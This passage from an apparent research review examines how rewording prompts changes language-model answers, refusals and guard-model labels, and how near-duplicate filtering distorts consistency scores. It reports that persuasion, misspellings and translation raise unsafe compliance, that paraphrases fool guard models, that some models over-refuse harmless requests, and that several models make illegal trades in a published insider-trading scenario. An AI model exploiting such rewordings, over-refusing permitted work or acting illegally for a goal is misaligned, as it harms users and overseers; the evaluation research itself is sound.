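The typical outcome depends on whether models respond differently mainly to rewordings that are far from the original. Existing studies measure that distance in several ways, and their results are mixed.

In the most direct test, Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the embeddings of chest X-ray questions and their paraphrases across about 93,000 pairs. Pairs that flipped, meaning the model changed its answer, had an average cosine similarity of 0.966, and the other pairs averaged 0.969. The difference is statistically reliable because the sample is so large, but the correlation between similarity and flipping was only −0.09, so similarity accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation. For these questions, a similarity filter would delete flipping and non-flipping pairs at nearly the same rate, so its effect would be close to that of random deletion.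 All the paraphrases had already passed a check for equivalent meaning, which narrows the range of similarities and may weaken the correlation.

The kind of rewording mattered more than the embedding distance. Swapping in a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", changed the answer in 6 to 8 percent of cases, and rearranging the sentence changed it in 10 to 15 percent. Rewording how a question asks about presence or absence, such as from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?", changed it in 25 to 35 percent. This last kind also had the largest average embedding distance, but only by a small margin (0.274, against 0.237 for synonyms).

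Flips also occur between very similar questions. To study the internals of one of the models, Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 158 clear flips in which the question and its paraphrase had a similarity above 0.95. A filter with that threshold and the same embeddings would class all these pairs as near-duplicates.

One result on refusals of harmless requests suggests that a near-duplicate filter removes the pairs more likely to show severe confusion. Anonto and colleagues compare each refused prompt with the most similar prompts that the model accepted. Their confusion score combines differences in token embeddings, in the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens, and in how predictable the model finds the whole prompt. The scores varied widely even among prompts with a similarity between 0.9 and 1.0. Among low-risk prompts close in meaning to their originals, 59 percent of refusals counted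 as severely confused when the wording overlapped heavily with the original, compared with 27 percent when it overlapped little.

These percentages are based on very few refusals. The refusal rates imply about 32 in the high-overlap group and 11 in the low-overlap group, all from one model, Mistral 7B. The score is also weaker evidence than a count of how often close rewordings get different responses, because it measures how differently the model processes two prompts, and the accepted prompts used for comparison can come from other paraphrase groups.

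Other results point the opposite way. In *SPENCE*, Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested models that turn a plain-language question into a database query. They had GPT-5 write ten rewordings of each question, then ranked them by how many changes it takes to turn the original's grammatical structure into the rewording's. On Spider, the oldest of four benchmarks, accuracy fell from the closest rewording onwards, and the loss exceeded 10 to 15 percentage points for the most distant ones. On two benchmarks from 2019, accuracy held steady or rose slightly for the closest rewordings and then fell. On BIRD, released in 2023, accuracy barely changed with distance.

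A near-duplicate filter on the three older benchmarks would mostly delete rewordings that the models handle well and keep those they handle badly. Some of the drop in performance could come from rewordings that changed the question, since people judged only a little over 85 percent of a sample to be equivalent. But that share did not vary systematically with distance, so changed meaning is unlikely to explain why the losses grew with distance. Safarzadeh and colleagues attribute the contrast with BIRD to models having seen the older benchmarks in training. If they are right, the relation between distance and failure depends on a model's training data as well as the wording. They measured grammatical distance, which an embedding filter would capture only in part.

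Yu and colleagues found no such pattern in the structure of factual questions. The rewordings that caused errors had much the same lengths and depths of grammatical structure as those that didn't. When they embedded each question together with the model's answer, the rewordings that caused errors were farther from the original. But some of this distance comes from the answers themselves, because a wrong answer differs from a right one however the question is worded. A filter compares only the questions, so it couldn't use this distance.

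One reason for the weak link with embedding distance is that the filter and the tested model represent prompts differently. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, measure distance between the hidden states of the tested model, which are the lists of numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Let h₀ and h₁ be the states for two prompts, and P₀ and P₁ the probabilities that the model then gives to a particular next piece of text. For nearby states,

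|log P₁ − log P₀| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖, approximately

where g is the gradient, which describes how quickly log P changes as the state moves away from h₀. If the gradient has length 0.1 and the states are 2 apart, the log-probability can change by at most about 0.2, so the probability can rise by at most about 22 percent. A large distance permits a bigger change but doesn't force one.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the internal states for two prompts with the same meaning grew from nearly zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last, so the formula sets only a loose limit. When Liu and Chu forced the two states to be equal at a chosen layer, the model consistently became less sensitive to wording, which supports the view that the distance causes some of the variation. The models they tested had at most 4 billion parameters, and the formula ignores curvature, which matters when states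 are far apart.

Liu and Chu then changed one to three words in each prompt. Typing errors moved the hidden states furthest, followed by formatting errors such as stray spaces and capitals, and then by synonyms. A typing error breaks a word into different fragments from the ones the model usually processes. Yet a prompt with one mistyped letter shares nearly all its characters with the original, so most filters would treat it as a near-duplicate. Filters are therefore especially likely to remove typing errors, the edits that disturbed the model most in this test.

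Distance predicted failure on some database benchmarks but hardly predicted it for X-ray questions, and the relationship may be reversed for refusals. These results don't support a general rule that near-duplicates are safe to delete from a consistency test.

### Filtering within a paraphrase group

Researchers who write paraphrases on purpose often also filter out those that barely change the original. Faghih and colleagues drop a paraphrase if the words it shares with the original make up at least 80 percent of the shorter text. Anonto and colleagues set a 90 percent limit on shared characters.

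If a model handles trivial rewrites the same way as the original wording, filtering out the rewrites lowers its measured consistency. Suppose a researcher adds five near-copies of a successful wording to each of the 100 intents, and the model succeeds on all of them. Pairwise agreement rises from 0.92 to 0.96 and the average failure rate falls from 4 to 2 percent, while the any-wording failure rate remains 20 percent. Removing the near-copies reverses these changes, even though the model's behaviour on any given wording stays the same.

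Both agreement scores are valid, but for different pools of wordings. The lower score suits a researcher studying how a model responds to real changes in phrasing. The higher score may better reflect everyday use if most users phrase the request in nearly the same words.

Yu and colleagues' experiments suggest how large the difference can be. They had several models write eight rewordings of each question, discarded any that changed the meaning, and gave the rest to Qwen3-8B to answer. Qwen3-8B's own rewordings tended to be near-copies, with an average diversity score of 0.48 on a separate set of questions. The other two models in the table wrote more varied ones.

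| Model that wrote the rewordings | Diversity | PopQA, average accuracy | PopQA, all-wordings accuracy | SimpleQuestions, average accuracy | SimpleQuestions, all-wordings accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.48 | 17.1% | 9.2% | 24.5% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.89 | 16.7% | 7.9% | 22.2% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.88 | 15.9% | 6.1% | 21.6% | 5.7% |

On SimpleQuestions, average accuracy was about three percentage points lower with DeepSeek-V3's rewordings than with the near-copies, but all-wordings accuracy fell by almost half. Removing near-copies from a paraphrase group would also lower the score. However, Qwen3-8B had phrased the near-copies itself, so part of the gap may come from it answering its own phrasing more accurately.

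Removing trivial rewrites raises the consistency score if the model fails on them. A limit on character overlap excludes most prompts with a single typing error, so a test that uses one can't show whether typing errors change the model's behaviour.

### Groups that mix intents

Some testers also use a similarity threshold to decide which prompts belong to the same paraphrase group. If the threshold is too low, a group can contain prompts with different intents, as with the "cancel" and "renew" prompts. *Investigating the use of Paraphrase Generation for Question Reformulation* (2022) reports a cosine similarity of 0.93 for "What is the Statue of Liberty?" and "Where is the Statue of Liberty?". A threshold of 0.90 would put both questions in one group, and a model that answered them correctly would appear to contradict itself.

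This error can produce the same score as real inconsistency. Suppose that 20 of 100 groups each contain four wordings of one question and a fifth question with a different answer. A model that answers all 500 questions correctly then has a pairwise agreement of 0.92, the same as the model that fails on one wording in each of 20 intents.

Comparing correctness instead of answers removes the false contradictions, but a group can still have mixed outcomes because the model lacks a fact. For example, a model may correctly answer what the Statue of Liberty is but not where it stands. The tester would mistake this for sensitivity to wording.

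Merged groups also inflate the any-wording failure rate, because each group contains more prompts that could fail. If a loose threshold merged the 100 intents into 50 groups of ten prompts, and the 20 intents with a failure all landed in different groups, the rate would rise from 20 to 40 percent even though the prompts and responses hadn't changed.

In addition to using similarity, Sadanandan and Behzadan had a language model check every paraphrase, and they kept it only if it would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original question for every possible X-ray. The check rejected 93.3 percent of the paraphrases that used negation. Many of these turn a question like "Is there X?" into "Is X absent?", so a consistent model that answers yes to the first should answer no to the second. If these had stayed in, the test would have counted correct answers as flips.

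Even a careful check leaves some errors, and their effect is magnified in scores that count any disagreement within a group. For school mathematics problems, human reviewers agreed with Faghih and colleagues' automatic check on 92.4 percent of the pairs they reviewed. If the remaining 7.6 percent were all rewordings that had changed the question, and such errors occurred independently, about 47 percent of groups with eight rewordings would contain at least one. A stricter check raised agreement to about 97.7 percent, which would reduce that share to about 17 percent. Not every changed question has a different answer, so the effect on the share of mixed outcomes would be smaller than these figures.

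### The missing threshold experiment

No published study appears to vary a filter's threshold and measure consistency at each setting, but two studies each do half of the experiment.

*Can Large Language Models Make Everyone Happy?* (2026) compares several settings of SimHash, the bit-string method, with an embedding filter. The embedding filter discarded more of the prompts than SimHash (14.7 against 6.8 percent) but still left more near-duplicates behind (4.6 against 2.1 percent). The comparison also covers wrongly deleted prompts and the range of subjects that remain, but not how consistently any model responds to the prompts before and after filtering.

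Faghih and colleagues measure consistency under three filters, which test whether a rewording keeps its meaning rather than whether it is a near-duplicate. In the first, one language model judges the rewording, and the other two each require a second judge to agree. The score is the mismatch rate, the share of questions on which the outcome for the original wording differs from the majority outcome. The last three columns give results for mathematics problems, and the averages cover all 15 models.

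| Judges | Rewordings per question | Average mismatch rate | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.44 | 9.3% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini | 4.37 | 9.0% | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 | 7.30 | 8.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the filter is. The averages support this, but adding GPT-5 as a judge cut the mismatch rate by about a third for GPT-4.1 and by half for GPT-4.1-mini. When a model makes few mistakes, a handful of rewordings that change the question's meaning can account for much of its apparent inconsistency.

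The comparison is little help in measuring the loss from having fewer wordings, because a majority outcome is stable when wordings are removed. In the 100-intent example, the expected mismatch rate is 4 percent with three, four or five wordings, while the any-wording failure rate rises from 12 percent with three to 20 percent with five. The second filter in the table nearly halved the number of rewordings, which could have considerably lowered a score such as the share of mixed outcomes.

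A researcher could run the missing experiment on ParaGuard, the dataset of harmless requests that Anonto and colleagues built. It records each prompt's group, similarity to the original and character overlap, so the researcher could apply a filter at a series of thresholds and recalculate every score in this section. However, the dataset has no rewordings with a similarity below 0.60 or an overlap above 0.90.

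## How refusals vary when the same request is reworded

Zhou and colleagues measured how often models respond differently to several wordings of the same harmful request. They removed duplicates before adding the new wordings, so their results show what a tester would find with one wording and with several.

### Five forms of 370 harmful requests

The 370 requests come from HarmBench and AdvBench. They cover physical harm, cyber abuse and fraud (100 each) and violent wrongdoing (70). Zhou and colleagues tested each request in five forms:

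- the original English prompt
- an English paraphrase, made by machine-translating the prompt into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back
- a Chinese translation
- a mixture of English and Chinese
- an indirect or hypothetical question

The researchers prepared all the versions of each request in advance and sent the same texts to every model. Some earlier studies had asked the tested model itself to translate or rephrase the request, which mixes up its skill at rewording with its safety. Machine translation also avoids the refusals that language models often give when asked to reword a harmful request. The researchers used a language model only to write the indirect questions.

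Zhou and colleagues ran five models at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model nearly always choose the most likely next piece of text. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose developer made none of the tested models, judged the responses. To check the judge, a person labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's labels. Their agreement on unsafe compliance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

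### Similar averages from different failures

The table gives the share of the 370 requests on which each model complied unsafely.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | English and Chinese | Indirect question | At least one form | Safe in the original, unsafe in another form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 7.3% | 13.5% | 7.3% | 8.4% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 4.3% | 6.2% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
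| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.2% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.3% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 13.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 6.8% | 25.1% | 6.2% |

Averaged over the five models, the unsafe compliance rate stays between about 8 and 13 percent across all forms of the request. Zhou and colleagues compared each added form with the original for each model, using a test based only on the requests whose outcome changed. Six of the 20 comparisons showed statistically significant changes, five of which were decreases in unsafe compliance. The one significant increase was for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where 24 requests became unsafe and two became safe. The tests had limited power. The median comparison had only 26 changed requests, so it could reliably detect only splits at least as uneven as about 20 to 6.

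The averages look stable because the models fail on different requests in different forms. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied unsafely with at most 14.9 percent of requests in any single form, but with 27.8 percent in at least one form. Testing each model only in its worst form would still understate the share of requests it fails in at least one form by 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points.

The last column of the table shows the unsafe cases that a test of only the original prompts would miss, as a share of all 370 requests. Of the requests that looked safe in their original wording, 6 to 15 percent became unsafe in another form.

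On average, one form chosen at random reveals 53 percent of the failures seen across all five. Two forms reveal 73 percent and three reveal 85 percent. The original prompts alone reveal 58 percent, ranging from 43 percent for GPT-4o to 75 percent for DeepSeek-V3. These percentages apply only to this set of forms, and a sixth form would probably lower them all by revealing more failures.

Refusals varied more than unsafe compliance. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused some forms but not others for 38.6 percent of the requests, compared with 23.5 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 15 to 18 percent for the two GPT models. A model can stop refusing without giving any useful help, so not all of these changes are dangerous.

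### Other explanations for the variation

Some of the new failures could be due to chance. To test this, Zhou and colleagues sent the original prompts five times each to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. None of the 370 requests went from a safe response to an unsafe one, even though 98 percent of DeepSeek-V3's repeated responses differed in wording. Random variation therefore probably does not explain these two models' new failures. Zhou and colleagues did not rerun the prompts on the other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the most new failures. At the higher temperatures common in ordinary use, random variation would cause some additional failures.

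Judging errors are a more serious concern, because a single response wrongly labeled unsafe, out of five, makes the whole request count as a failure. If the judge mislabeled 1 percent of safe responses as unsafe, independently each time, the four added forms would produce about four percentage points of false new failures. The reruns suggest that random errors are rarer than this, at least on responses to the original prompts, but the judge could still misread responses to one particular form. When GPT-4o judged 250 of the responses as a check, it agreed with Claude on 95.2 percent of them, but mostly on safe ones. One judge marked 21 responses as unsafe and the other marked 19, with only 14 in common.

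Rewording a request can also change its intent. The judge rated the intent as preserved in 92 to 94 percent of the machine-translated forms but in only 82 percent of the indirect questions, some of which had become abstract discussion. This may partly explain why models gave less harmful help in response to the indirect questions. Excluding the altered versions lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's any-wording failure rate only from 27.8 to 25.9 percent and did not change the rates for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. But the same judge rated both the intent and the responses, so its errors on the two could be related.

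The study has other limits. Only one person checked the labels. Three of the four added forms depend on the same machine translation tool, so they are less varied than they appear. Zhou and colleagues say these three share Chinese machine translation, but Chinese is not among the languages they list for the paraphrases. They also cut responses off at 256 tokens (words or parts of words), so they may have missed harmful detail later in a response. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025.

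The figures of 5.4 to 13.0 percent do not estimate how much a near-duplicate filter would hide, because a filter that compares words could not match a Chinese translation with its English original. The English paraphrases are the most likely near-duplicates, and the averages give a minimum for how often they changed the outcome. DeepSeek-V3 complied unsafely with 70 original prompts and 51 paraphrases, so at least 19 requests went from unsafe to safe. GPT-4o complied unsafely with 20 originals and 26 paraphrases, so at least six went from safe to unsafe. If a benchmark builder had kept the paraphrases instead of the originals, DeepSeek-V3's score would have improved by five points.

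### Refusals of harmless requests

Zhou and colleagues repeated the procedure with the 250 safe prompts from XSTest. Depending on the model, 6 to 18 percent of these prompts received an answer in the original wording but a refusal in another. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, this rate was higher than the rate of new unsafe responses, while for the other three models it was lower. Rewording therefore seems both to add refusals and to remove them. The two sets of prompts cover different topics, and XSTest's prompts contain alarming words by design, so the rates are not directly comparable.

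Rewording can affect one model's refusals much more than another's. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) began 200 requests about sexual offences with an introduction saying that the user was a lawyer, then reworded the introduction. A Llama model refused 11 requests with one version and 12 with the other. Apertus, another open model, refused 34 with the original introduction and 57 with the reworded one.

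*Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) tested requests for recommendations of doctors, nursing homes and other services. In one condition, a wording that asked for a list never drew a refusal, while wordings that asked for advice or asked about trust drew refusals 64 to 84 percent of the time for doctors and nursing homes. These wordings arguably have different intents, so a model can reasonably list local doctors and still decline to say which one to trust.

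### ParaGuard

ParaGuard, Anonto and colleagues' dataset of harmless requests, has far more paraphrase groups. Each of its 2,000 original prompts has five rewordings, which change the vocabulary or formality, make keywords softer or harsher, or rewrite the whole prompt. Each rewording had to have an embedding similarity of at least 0.60, a character overlap of at most 0.90, and a combined risk score between 0.30 and 0.70 from three moderation models.

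The final dataset has 10,724 prompts, which implies that about 87 percent of the rewordings passed the checks. Passing does not guarantee that a rewording kept the original intent. Cao found that embedding models can give a sentence and its negation a similarity score above 0.90, so a minimum of 0.60 would let through many rewordings that reverse the meaning.

Anonto and colleagues' confusion score compares a refused prompt with an accepted one by how differently the model processes them. The confusion index of a refused prompt is its average score against the five most similar accepted prompts. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75.

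| Model | Prompts refused | Refusal rate | Average confusion index | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 6,670 | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 499 | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| o3 | 874 | 8.1% | 0.743 | 29.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 517 | 4.8% | 0.715 | 20.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 409 | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 204 | 1.9% | 0.683 | 2.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 500 | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% |

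Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost exactly the same number of prompts, but 204 of Mistral's refusals counted as severely confused, compared with two of Qwen's. Anonto and colleagues conclude that two models can refuse equally often while one is much less consistent. They also point out that a stricter model is not necessarily more confused. OpenAI's o3 refused nearly twice as many prompts as Mistral 7B but had a lower confusion rate.

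The hundred-to-one ratio depends heavily on the cut-off. The two models' average indices differ by only 0.067, and the cut-off of 0.75 is just above Mistral's average but far above Qwen's. If the indices follow a bell curve with the standard deviations that Anonto and colleagues report, a cut-off of 0.70 would give confusion rates of roughly 83 percent for Mistral and 19 percent for Qwen, a ratio of about four to one.

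The index may also not be comparable between the two models. It combines each model's own embeddings and probabilities, so one model could score higher just because it represents all prompts as further apart. Calculating the same score for pairs of accepted prompts would help to check this. If Mistral's accepted pairs also scored about 0.74, its high index would be weak evidence about refusals.

The most direct measure would be the share of paraphrase groups in which the model refuses some prompts and accepts others. The refusal rate only loosely limits that share. For example, 500 refusals could completely fill fewer than 100 groups, leaving almost no mixed groups, or be spread one per group over 500 groups, making a quarter of all groups mixed. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B could be at opposite ends of that range or close together.

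### Refusals identified by keywords

Another weakness of ParaGuard is that its refusal labels come from keyword searches. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) compared several labelling methods with thousands of human labels. Keyword matching had a kappa of only 0.37 for agreement with the human labels, compared with 0.79 for GPT-4o and 0.81 for a small model they trained for the task. Zhou and colleagues also found that phrase matching missed most refusals that avoided standard wording.

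Both comparisons used harmful requests, and keyword matching may make different errors on harmless ones. A helpful answer can contain "can't", as in advice on what to do if you can't find a receipt. If that happened in only 2 percent of Mistral 7B's responses to ParaGuard, keyword matching would wrongly count about 200 answers as refusals, or two fifths of the model's total refusals. Such errors could also make a model look more inconsistent than it is, because it might give the same advice twice and use "can't" only once.

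### Twenty rewordings in SORRY-Bench

Xie and colleagues designed SORRY-Bench to cover topics and styles of wording evenly. They point out that every prompt in AdvBench is an instruction, so that dataset cannot be used to test how a model responds to the same request phrased as a question. SORRY-Bench has 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories, and 20 rewordings of each request. Six of the rewordings change the writing style, five add persuasion, four encode the text, and five translate it into another language.

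The table shows how two of the milder changes affected the share of unsafe requests that eight models fulfilled.

| Model | Original | As a question | With misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +2 points | +5 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | −1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +2 | +8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | −1 | +1 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | −1 | +12 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | −8 | −2 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | −13 | +2 |
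| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | −11 | +1 |

Misspelling words in a prompt or phrasing it as a question leaves most of its words or letters in place, so many filters would treat the result as a near-duplicate. Yet misspellings raised Gemma's rate from 18 to 30 percent, and the question phrasing lowered Mistral's from 67 to 54 percent. Xie and colleagues tested each prompt once at a temperature of 0.7, so differences of two or three points could be chance.

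Other changes had larger effects. One change of writing style raised the compliance rate for all eight models, by 8 to 19 points, and persuasion raised it by up to 67 points. Encoding the request usually lowered the rate, mainly because the models could not decode the text and their nonsensical responses counted as refusals. Translation into less common languages raised the rate by 20 points or more for some models and lowered it by as much for others, while GPT-4o's rate changed by at most four points. The largest effects came from changes that add material to the request or disguise it, and a near-duplicate filter would often not remove such versions.

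These averages also understate how many requests changed outcome. GPT-4o's two-point increase for questions could mean that about nine responses became unsafe, or that 50 became unsafe and 41 became safe. Zhou and colleagues found such offsetting changes behind similar averages. SORRY-Bench dates from 2024, and none of the models in the table is current.

### Guard models that judge responses

Many AI products use a guard model, a separate model that checks whether a response is safe before the user sees it. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested whether six guard models give the same label to different wordings of a response. The study varied the wording of responses rather than users' requests, but its results matter for consistency tests because testers use similar models as judges. If a model refuses twice in different words and the judge labels only one refusal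 as safe, the test will wrongly count the model as inconsistent.

Pinneri and Louizos had a small language model paraphrase responses to prompts about social groups. A guard model gives each response a score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with 0.5 as the threshold between the two labels. The table shows the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase got a different label from the original, by the original response's score.

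| Guard model | 0 to 0.25 | Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

After paraphrasing, responses that a guard model had rated clearly safe almost always kept that label, but those it had rated clearly unsafe were often relabeled safe, which is the more dangerous error. Some of these rates probably come from very few responses, since 35.7 percent matches 5 in 14 and 83.3 percent matches 5 in 6.

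Some paraphrases also changed the meaning. In one published example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence allows authorised people in, so the guard model may have been right to score it differently. Pinneri and Louizos used the same small model to check the paraphrases. On a standard set of sentence pairs, 64 percent of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. Accepting only its most confident decisions raised that figure.

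They then trained the guard models to give all the paraphrases of a response similar scores. This cut the average rate of label changes by about 58 percent, but that average gives the three score ranges equal weight, however many responses each contains, so it doesn't show how often labels change overall. Accuracy on a separate safety test rose for five of the six models. On unusual writing styles that the models had not seen in training, clearly safe responses changed label more often than before for three of the six.

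A consistency score is not enough by itself, because a guard model that labelled every response as safe would be perfectly consistent. In one version of the training, Pinneri and Louizos used the average score of the paraphrases as each guard model's target. Labels then changed much less often, but the models also became more likely to label responses as safe, and their accuracy fell.

### Rewordings of a published safety scenario

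The largest differences between near-identical prompts come from two studies by Aithos, a research foundation. Both use a scenario from Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) in which a model acts as a trading agent and must decide whether to use an illegal tip to save its company.

Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, tested seven models on 36 altered versions of a scenario in which the model could make an illegal trade, running each version 300 times. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade. The other four models made it often, at rates that depended heavily on the version. For Llama 3.3 70B, the highest and lowest rates were 88.7 percentage points apart.

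Some of the versions changed only names. When Henselmans and Prinzhorn changed the name of the trading company, Llama 3.3 made the illegal trade in the following shares of runs:

| Company name | Illegal trades |
|---|---|
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
| WhiteStone Inc (original) | 77.3% |
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |

With 300 runs, chance would normally move each rate by no more than about six points. Two long prompts that differ only in a company's name share nearly all their words, so almost any near-duplicate filter would remove one of them. The measured rate would then be 43 or 88 percent, depending on which prompt the builder kept.

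All four models that made illegal trades did so more often with the original scenario than, on average, with the altered versions. Henselmans and Libert (2026), in *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, then tested 200 versions of different lengths. Claude Sonnet 4 again never made the trade. Llama 3.3 made it in over 85 percent of runs with the published prompt but only about 1 percent with much shorter versions, and Qwen 3 dropped from about 31 percent to almost none. Much shorter versions may leave out some of the pressure on the trading agent, though, so part of the difference could come from the content of the scenario.

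Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, a longer report on the same experiment, suggests that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 may have learned the behaviour from copies of the scenario in their training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Haiku 3 also behaved worst near the published wording, and its training data predates the scenario's publication. Selection could also play a part, since researchers tend to publish a scenario because it produces bad behaviour, and most rewordings will probably produce less of it. A builder who always keeps the published wording would then overstate how often a model misbehaves.

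Filtering would not have changed the results for the three models that refused every time in the 36-version test. Henselmans and Prinzhorn acknowledge that one scenario can't show that these models are equally consistent in other scenarios.

### Newer models

Changing individual words still affects refusals in some models released in 2026. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested five Qwen3.5 models on harmful prompts that they had refused. Substituting words removed between 8 and 20 percent of the refusals, with the smallest effect on the largest model. But the share of responses that a separate model classified as harmful changed by less than three percentage points, so most of the lost refusals did not become harmful responses. A consistency score based on refusals would therefore make these models look more dangerous than they are.

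*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) put 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that scores on the older over-refusal tests have little room left to improve. Average scores on those tests therefore reveal little about newer models. The researchers had removed duplicates and sent each prompt once in the main test, so the result doesn't show whether the models would also answer the same requests if they were reworded.

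The companies' own safety reports also mostly give averages, which don't show how much a model's response depends on the wording of a request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of difficult conversations in which the model responded safely, because scores on its older standard tests were already fairly close to the maximum. It also says that GPT-6 Astra refuses harmless requests less often than its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the model rarely refuses harmless requests on sensitive topics, but responds badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

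OpenAI reports one measure that resembles all-wordings accuracy. In its tests against automated attackers, GPT-6 Astra passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every one of a set number of attempts, and it did better than earlier models. The attackers adapt to the model's responses over several turns, so the test measures how well the model resists deliberate attack, not how it responds when an ordinary user rewords a request.

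## How factual and mathematical answers vary when the question is reworded

Factual and mathematical questions have correct answers, so a tester can grade the responses to every wording against the same answer key. That makes it easier to tell a model whose answers change with the wording from one that is consistently wrong. In a refusal test, a judge has to decide what counts as a refusal or as usable help, and the judge's errors can look like inconsistency in the model.

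### Thirteen models on four benchmarks

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on samples from four benchmarks. The factual questions came from SimpleQA (1,129 questions) and TruthfulQA (511), which targets common misconceptions. The mathematics problems came from GSM8K (989) and the harder MATH-500 (152).

GPT-4.1-mini wrote each rewording from a hint, such as to reorder the clauses or use a casual tone. Besides the 80 percent limit on shared words, a rewording had to pass two checks of its meaning. GPT-4.1-mini had to label it as having the same meaning as the original question, and an entailment model had to assign a probability of at least 0.75 to entailment in each direction.

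Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs. Their agreement with the automatic checks was 92.4 percent for GSM8K, 94.6 percent for MATH-500, 96.9 percent for SimpleQA and 98.0 percent for TruthfulQA.

The models used deterministic decoding, so they did not choose words at random. Average accuracy across all wordings was mostly within five points of accuracy on the original questions, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. Outcomes on individual questions were much less stable. In the main comparison, the outcome for the original wording differed from the majority outcome on up to 23 percent of questions, and up to 47 percent of paraphrase groups had conflicting outcomes. Both maximums came from Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model. For GPT-4.1, the original wording differed from the majority on 3 to 14 percent of questions, depending on the benchmark, and 8 to 30 percent of paraphrase groups had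 conflicting outcomes.

Qwen3 1.7B's average accuracy on TruthfulQA was 16.9 percent both on the original questions and by majority outcome, which hid changes in individual answers. Of the 65 questions the model first answered correctly, about 22 were no longer correct by majority outcome, while about 22 others became correct. Graders labeled answers to factual questions correct, incorrect or not attempted, and about 45 more questions moved between the last two labels. In total, the label changed on 23 percent of the questions, but only about half of those changes involved a correct answer.

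On SimpleQA, this model had conflicting outcomes in 47 percent of the groups but answered at least one wording correctly in only 2.4 percent. Nearly all the conflicts were therefore between answering wrongly and declining to answer. These conflicts still matter to users, who may get a false answer to one wording and no answer to another.

### Correct in every wording, or only in some

The table shows how far accuracy depends on the number of wordings a model has to get right.

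| Model and benchmark | Original wording | Average over wordings | At least one wording | Every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 17.4% | 31.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6% | 55.8% | 72.2% | 40.2% |

Of the SimpleQA questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in the original wording, it answered fewer than two in five correctly in every wording. For GPT-4.1, the share was about two thirds.

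Faghih and colleagues argue that a model that answers at least one wording of a question correctly probably knows the answer, because a lucky guess is unlikely when the question is open-ended. They tried to recover this knowledge by having models reword the question themselves before answering. The share of correct answers rose for six of seven models, but some of the gain may come from models guessing more often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent because it declined less often.

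A reworded question can also be easier than the original. In Singh and colleagues' mathematics problems, models sometimes did better after rewording because the new version removed an ambiguity in the original.

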